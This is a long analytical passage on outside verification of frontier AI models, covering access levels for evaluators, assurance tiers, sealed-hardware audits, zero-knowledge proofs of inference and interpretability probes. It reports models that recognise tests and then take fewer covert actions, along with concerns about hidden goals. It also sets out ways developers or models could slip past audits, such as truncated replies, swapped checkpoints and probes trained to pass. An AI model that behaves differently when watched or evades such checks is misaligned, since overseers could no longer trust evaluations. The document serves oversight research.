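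The Commission also needs staff who can use the access. The Code's chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and warned that no one there was responsible for keeping up with developments in frontier AI.

California's SB 53 relies more on publication. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage risk, including the risk from models they use only internally (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although it is legally unclear what counts as one. Californians can therefore read a document that Europeans may see only in summary, but how much the law demands of a company depends on what the company promises. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries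 such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, and a company that promises only to consider pausing development could hardly break that promise.

### Models that recognise tests

Access matters more when a model can tell it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues that such models may behave better in tests than in use, so black-box results are no longer good enough evidence about deception.

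Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, studied this with OpenAI by editing the reasoning of the o3 model. The model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed passages suggesting that it was being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. Because the two changes had opposite effects, editing alone is unlikely to explain both. An evaluator who could only send prompts would have measured the 13.2% rate but could not have discovered that it depended on these passages.

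Reading the chain of thought helps only if the model writes its suspicions down. Mythos Preview did so 0.8% of the time, but when Anthropic examined its internal activity, it found signs that the model recognised a test 6.5% of the time. Each kind of access therefore lets an evaluator answer a different question about a model that behaved well:

| Access | Question the evaluator can answer |
|---|---|
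| Prompts and answers | Did the model behave well in the test? |
| Chain of thought | Did it write that it was in a test? |
| Ability to edit the chain of thought | Do such thoughts change its behaviour? |
| Activations | Might it have recognised the test without writing so? |
| Ability to suppress the internal signal | Does it behave worse when it seems less aware of the test? |

Apollo wants evaluators to have at least the raw chain of thought, activations, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and the ability to fine-tune the model. It also argues that if a company's own testers suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, outside testers should be able to do the same.

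Apollo would benefit from this access, since it evaluates models for the leading laboratories. The o3 experiment is stronger evidence than the 6.5% figure, because it measured behaviour directly, whereas the figure depends on interpreting internal activity, which can produce false results. But the case for parity doesn't depend on that figure, because a company that uses a method to decide whether its own model is safe can hardly argue that the method is useless to outsiders.

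### What developers supply now

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside testers of GPT-5 received early checkpoints, some of OpenAI's own results and versions with fewer safeguards. Testers of biological and cyber risks could compare the model with and without safeguards, and several organisations could read its chain of thought. The paper does not mention giving anyone activations or gradients.

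OpenAI asked outsiders to review, rather than repeat, an experiment on gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights. Its staff had fine-tuned the model to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it, and few outsiders have the infrastructure to do this. The reviewers saw samples of the results, and OpenAI changed the final procedure on their advice. Such a review can expose a weak method, but the reviewers largely have to trust that the company ran the experiment as described.

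OpenAI's testers sign confidentiality agreements. Under its sample contract, they need OpenAI's written approval to publish, and results from unreleased models are confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and METR and Apollo are among those that have published after such a review. It offers to pay all its testers regardless of what they find, and some decline. These terms fit awkwardly with the Code's idea of independence because OpenAI can prevent testers from sharing their conclusions, even though it may not control what they conclude.

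Evaluators are often short of time as well. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the 20 business days in the Code.

The public gets much less than the testers do. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite an average transparency score of 40 out of 100 from the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates AI companies on what they disclose. A weighted average for the leading developers fell nine points in a year. Six major developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored zero for information about their models. No major developer adequately reported how much of its test material had appeared in its training data. Without that information, an outsider can't tell whether a model solved a test problem or remembered the answer.

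### One claim under three proposals

Suppose a developer claims "no uplift above threshold" for biological weapons. Uplift is the extra help a person gets from the model, and the threshold is how much help the developer has decided would be too much. To check the claim, an outsider needs the threshold and the reason for it, the test questions, the scoring method and a version of the model without safeguards. The developer can't safely publish all of these.

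#### How much an audit can establish

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit justifies. Applied to the uplift claim, they would work roughly like this:

| Level | Time and access | What the audit could establish | What it could miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, with logits, chains of thought and the option to switch off filters | Standard tests found no uplift above the threshold | Abilities that only skilled testers can bring out; concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
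| AAL-2 | Months; some internals, samples of logs, unredacted safety arguments and staff interviews | A sample of the company's uplift tests gave the same results again, on the model that customers use | Problems outside the sample; sustained concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years; white-box access to every model, plus training data and computing records | The company probably hasn't misreported its tests or hidden a major training run | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
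| AAL-4 | Continuous; several audit teams, tamper-evident logs and hardware inspections | The same, even if the company is trying hard to deceive the auditors | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-1 to be the highest level reached in current practice. They recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies, and considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. They also wanted audit conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change. For example, a conclusion about uplift might lapse if the company gave the model new tools or weakened a filter.

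These levels differ from the access levels AL1 to AL3, which Charnock and colleagues use for black-box, grey-box and white-box access. An evaluator could have white-box access (AL3) for three days and still be able to justify very little confidence.

#### What a paper may claim

Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to require a "claim inventory" that lists each safety claim in a research paper, its scope, its uncertainties and the artifacts needed to evaluate it. Each claim also gets a tier. Tier 1 claims come with public artifacts. For Tier 2, a confidential panel examines the artifacts and publishes a short statement. For Tier 3, not even a panel can see the artifacts, so the authors may mention the claim as context but may not use it to justify a release.

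They illustrate this with an invented paper about a model called Frontier-7B. Its main claim is that the model stays below a "medium uplift" threshold on 2,400 private prompts. This is a Tier 2 claim, so the panel receives the prompts, the judge's instructions, the scores, the reason for the threshold and access to the checkpoint. The panel finds the claim adequately supported but publishes three caveats. The automated judge disagreed with most human raters on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample, the testers didn't let the model work as an agent, and nobody checked whether the model recognised that it was being tested. If the sample was representative, the judge may have mislabelled about 190 of the 2,400 answers, which could matter a great deal if the model came close to the threshold.

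Under Tier 3, the authors could not have claimed that the model was below the threshold. This is the proposal's main strength, and it requires only 40 to 60 hours of panel time per paper. But it produces no new evidence, the pilot would cover at most five papers per conference cycle, and a company can avoid it by publishing elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that laboratories want the legitimacy of peer review. That may be true of their research papers, but Anthropic released its Mythos Preview reports without a conference's approval.

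#### How to give access safely

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) starts from the developer's worries. The report, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank, draws on 39 experts and had financial or other support from Google. It includes a matrix that rates the severity of seven security risks for each type of access: model theft, reconstruction of the model's abilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that persists. The ratings help the parties choose protections and decide who is responsible for them.

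For the uplift claim, the developer and evaluator would first list the access that the test requires. A version of the model without safeguards could help somebody build a weapon if it leaked, so they might let only a few named people use it, for a fixed period. The test questions and answers could also be dangerous, so the two parties might keep that material on a secured system. Setting out the risks separately would make it harder for a developer to refuse all access because one kind is dangerous.

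The matrix can't establish whether the uplift claim is true, and Hurel and colleagues don't try to define how much access is sufficient. A developer could follow their advice carefully and still give evaluators too little access to reach a conclusion, so the matrix would work best alongside a requirement such as AAL-2.

### Objections to deeper access

An auditor may be reluctant to criticise a company that pays it. OpenAI says payment never depends on the result, but Brundage and colleagues consider this insufficient, because the auditor may still hope for more work or continued access. They recommend limits on how much revenue an auditor gets from one client and waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and AI companies. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. But even an unpaid evaluator needs the company's permission to test the next model, so changing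 who pays would solve only part of the problem. The Code helps a little by requiring companies to publish their criteria for choosing post-release evaluators.

Audits also take money and staff time, and a month of outside testing could delay a release. Brundage and colleagues give their cost estimates with "very high uncertainty", but a leading AI company can afford even several million dollars a year. Skilled people may be harder to find. Charnock and colleagues suggest using standard terms, so that the parties don't negotiate every evaluation from scratch, and assigning a single employee to coordinate each one.

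Evaluators could leak what they learn, or unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Other industries manage these risks with temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and rules that limit each person to the information they need. A good confidentiality agreement would protect the company's secrets without letting the company suppress the evaluators' conclusions.

Theft of the weights is the most serious worry. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have already taken AI research from at least two frontier companies. Even logits can reveal details such as a model's size. But evaluators can study activations without a copy of the weights, either through a controlled interface or on the company's premises. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have also tried sealed hardware that protects both the model and the tests, though as of January 2026 only on small, non-production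 systems.

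## Checking a model without seeing it: sealed hardware and cryptographic proofs

Often, a developer doesn't want to hand over its model's weights, and an outside evaluator doesn't want to reveal test questions that the developer could train its next model on. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) would prefer evaluators to work on the developer's premises. They consider this not currently feasible, so they look at safeguards for remote work, including sealed hardware.

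Sealed hardware can run a secret test on a secret model and sign the score. Cryptographic proofs can show that a model with secret weights gave a particular answer, without special hardware. Both methods now work on real language models, but they confirm only that a particular calculation produced a particular result.

### How a sealed test works

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed area of a computer that encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's operator can't look inside or interfere. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that tests language models in one. Suppose an auditor has 500 secret prompts and a developer has secret weights. The audit runs as follows:

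1. The enclave starts from a software image that anyone can inspect, and creates a pair of encryption keys. The private key never leaves the enclave.
2. The hardware computes a measurement, which is a set of hashes that identify the software it loaded. It signs the measurement and the enclave's public key with a secret key belonging to the hardware's maker. This signed statement is called an attestation.
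3. The developer and the auditor check the signature and compare the measurement with that of the image they inspected. If both are right, they encrypt the weights and the test so that only this enclave can read them.
4. The enclave decrypts both, computes their hashes and runs the test, which returns a single overall score.
5. The hardware signs a second attestation, which links the score to the hashes of the weights and the test. The enclave publishes it in a public log and shuts down.

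An outsider can rebuild the software image from the published scripts, confirm that it matches the measurement, and check the signature on the score. This requires little computing power and no permission from the developer. But the outsider sees only a hash of the test. The auditor shares the questions with a regulator, and everyone else has to trust the auditor and the regulator that the test was good.

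Because the enclave releases only one score, it reveals little about the weights or the questions. Outsiders therefore can't relabel the answers with a different judge, and if the auditor's judge is broken, the hardware will sign the wrong score.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues ran a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, in an enclave on Amazon's cloud service. They compressed its weights to 4 bits each to save memory. The model answered 500 prompts from each of three public test sets: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (articles to summarise) and ToxicChat (user messages, some of them attempts at jailbreaks). Only ToxicChat measures harmful output. The researchers repeated the tests outside the enclave for comparison:

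| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Toxic answers | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 2.4% | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 2.0% | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 1.7% | 48.6% |
| Graphics card, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 2.6% | 58.9% |

Using four ordinary processor cores cost 21.7 times as much as using a graphics card, and adding the enclave roughly doubled that, to about 48 times. The paper gives 21.7 as the overhead, but that figure leaves out the enclave. At 1.84 tokens per second, an answer of 256 tokens, the longest the toxicity test allowed, takes more than two minutes.

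Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of only about five times on graphics cards that support sealed execution, such as NVIDIA's H100. But when they published, an enclave couldn't span several of these cards, which ruled out the largest models.

The 2.4% is 12 toxic answers out of 500, so the true rate could be between about 1% and 4%, and the differences in that column could easily be due to chance. The first three rows are runs of the same compressed model, but its MMLU accuracy varied from 48.6% to 52.6% because of random sampling. An attestation is good evidence that one run scored 51.4%, but another run might score differently.

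A developer could repeat an audit and advertise only the best score. The enclave publishes an attestation when it starts and when it finishes, so a public log of every start would reveal runs whose scores were never published.

### Trusting the hardware's maker

An attestation is worthless if somebody steals the maker's signing key or breaks into the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues cite a practical attack, published in 2025, that exploits how such hardware handles memory. When researchers find a weakness, outsiders can stop accepting attestations from the affected software, because the measurement identifies that software. Attestations from before the discovery are harder to trust or rule out, because an attacker may already have known about the weakness.

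Physical attacks are a particular concern because the company under audit may own the machine and control the data centre, which would give it plenty of time and opportunity to try one. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA's white paper on the H100 lists "sophisticated physical attacks" among the attacks the chip's protection doesn't cover.

One remedy is to run the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that an outsider can choose which maker to trust. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this weakens secrecy, because breaking any one of the enclaves then exposes the weights and the audit questions.

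### Proofs that need no special hardware

A developer can instead publish a commitment to its weights, like the hashes Anthropic published for undisclosed security flaws. It can later prove that the committed weights gave a particular answer to a particular prompt. The checker needs the commitment, the prompt, the answer and the proof. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the weights.

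The checker doesn't have to repeat the model's calculation, because a few random tests can expose an error anywhere in it. Language models spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that A × B = C. The checker can choose a random column of numbers, r, and compare two results:

```
A × (B × r)   and   C × r
```

To check a claim that matrices A and B multiply to give C, a verifier can multiply a random vector by B and then A, and compare the result with C times the same vector. If any entry in C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes about a trillion steps, while this check takes about 300 million. Proof systems for language models apply related tests to the whole calculation. The developer first commits to the intermediate results, so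 it can't adjust them after learning which random numbers the tests will use. In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer also masks those results.

Proofs have become much faster. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a test of the zero-knowledge system zkLLM on a model of that size, in which proving an entire run took 388.3 seconds and checking the proof took 2.36 seconds. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares published systems and finds proving times of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token.

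In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which can handle Llama 4 Maverick, a 400.7-billion-parameter model. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) reports that FlashProve proves about 111 tokens per second on one H100 and hides the weights. However, Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times.

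Solberg's own system, Sable, proved a 4,096-token run of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics card. Checking the proof took 19 seconds on one processor core. For a 500-prompt safety test in which each prompt and its answer together filled 4,096 tokens, the proofs would take about 13 hours and cost $32, and an outsider could check them in under three hours. The cost would be about $1.56 per 100,000 tokens, which is less than the 2025 enclave cost for a much smaller model. The comparison favors Sable, because the enclave had no graphics card.

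Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that secret weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, and recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

### What the proofs leave out

A developer has to run its own model to produce a zero-knowledge proof, so it sees the test questions, which an enclave could hide from it. The auditor can at least make the developer commit to its weights before it sees the questions, so that it can't adjust the model to them. The auditor then needs new questions for the next model, because the developer has already seen these.

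The proof may also cover less than the whole answer. By default, FlashProve checks one token per proof. An optional mode checks every token of a reply, but less strictly. Solberg adds that FlashProve accepts a reply that has been cut short as if it were complete. In a refusal test, a developer could cut off an answer just before it became harmful. Sable also proves where the reply stops and that the random choices came from a seed fixed in advance.

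Both systems avoid rounding differences by proving a version of the model that uses whole numbers, which doesn't always behave like the original. Solberg found that Sable's most likely next token differed from the original model's at 13.7% of positions, and FlashProve's at 6.8% and 9.4% in two sets of text. A different token near the start of an answer can decide whether the model refuses, though these figures don't measure refusal rates. A developer could avoid the problem by giving customers the whole-number version too.

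*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to prove the original floating-point calculation by checking random samples of it and allowing for rounding. Song designed the method to catch providers that save money by running a cheaper model, and its default settings are too loose for a safety test. A provider could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass, which is more than enough to turn some harmful answers into refusals. Lowering that limit to 10% of tokens would require 2,073 samples per answer instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much work to prove.

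For a published safety score, the two methods would give an outsider the following:

| Item | Sealed hardware | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| System | A hash of the weights | A commitment to the weights |
| Specification | A hash of the test | The prompts and the scoring rule |
| Evidence | A signed score | A proof for each answer |
| Tool | The enclave's software image and build scripts | The program that checks proofs |
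| Environment | The signed measurement | Not needed, because the arithmetic is exact |
| Assumptions | The hardware is secure and its maker honest | The cryptography is secure, and the whole-number version behaves like the original |
| Means | A few moments to check a signature | Seconds of computing per proof |

### From the tested model to the deployed one

A developer could sell a different checkpoint after an audit, and neither a signed score nor proofs from the audit would reveal the change. Customers therefore need evidence that the answers they receive come from the audited checkpoint.

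Schnabl and colleagues add a stage to check that customers are using the audited model. The developer also runs the product in an enclave, which compares the hash of the weights with the hash from the audit and stops if they differ. Each customer then gets an attestation that links the answer to the audit score. If the developer updates the weights, the hash changes and the model needs a new audit.

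Their design also allows an exception that weakens this link. If the full model doesn't fit in an enclave, the developer can have a compressed copy audited and give customers the original. An attestation shows that the copy came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the compressed copy's MMLU accuracy was 7.5 percentage points lower than the original's, partly because it had less room for text.

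FlashProve could provide similar evidence without an enclave, but few developers would accept its overhead on every answer. Customers might instead demand proofs for a random sample after receiving their answers. If a developer used another model for 5% of answers, it would have a 0.6% chance of escaping detection in a sample of 100. Sampling works only if the developer can't predict which answers customers will pick. Evidence about the weights doesn't cover the filters around them.

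### A pilot that looks inside the model

The methods so far establish how a model behaved on particular inputs. Seth and Sankarapu argue that regulators now want assurance about properties that these methods can't establish, such as the absence of hidden goals, because a model could conceal such goals during any behavioural test. They accept behavioural tests as evidence of bias or of a dangerous ability. They also reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents, and found that each made at least one safety claim that outsiders couldn't check with the access they normally get. That finding is tentative, because they read the primary text of only four and relied on secondary sources for the rest.

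One objection is that regulators don't need certainty, since aviation authorities accept evidence that a failure is unlikely, and better tests could support similar estimates for AI. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand how aircraft fail much better than anyone understands how a language model might. They also concede that many of the laws may be meant to require a documented process rather than proof about the model. This weakens their case against the laws, but not their warning that compliance doesn't prove a model has no hidden goals.

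They propose a voluntary pilot in which a developer makes a specific claim, for example that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. Alongside the refusal rate, the developer supplies three kinds of evidence from inside the model, and each has to meet a minimum that the verifier or another independent body sets beforehand:

| Evidence | How it works | Minimum |
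|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A simple classifier reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether a prompt calls for the claimed behaviour | An AUROC of 0.95, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1 |
| Activation patching | The tester replaces the activity of certain components to find out whether refusals depend on them | A change of 1.5 standard deviations in the refusal rate |
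| Comparison before and after training | The tester checks whether the mechanism appeared during safety training | Any positive difference |

The verifier repeats the work inside an enclave, using the developer's code and a fixed computing budget, such as one day on an H100. It must then publish whether it reproduced the evidence fully, partly or not at all. This rule stops the developer from suppressing a bad result, as it might under a confidentiality agreement that requires its approval to publish.

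However, the pilot wouldn't close the gap that Seth and Sankarapu describe, because it covers only claims that the verifier can test on held-back examples, such as a claim that the model refuses to help with weapons. It doesn't cover a claim that the model has no hidden goals, since nobody can list the situations in which an unknown goal would show.

A high threshold can also sound more reassuring than it is. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If only one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, about ten of every eleven warnings from such a probe would be false.

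Seth and Sankarapu consider the strongest objection to be that a probe can give the same result every time without detecting the mechanism that matters. They hope agreement between three methods will make this less likely, but acknowledge a developer could train a model to pass. They also think enclaves can already handle probes and smaller patching experiments on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not full patching experiments on models with 405 billion or more. If the pilot can't produce reproducible evidence, they want governments to narrow the claims that developers have to support.
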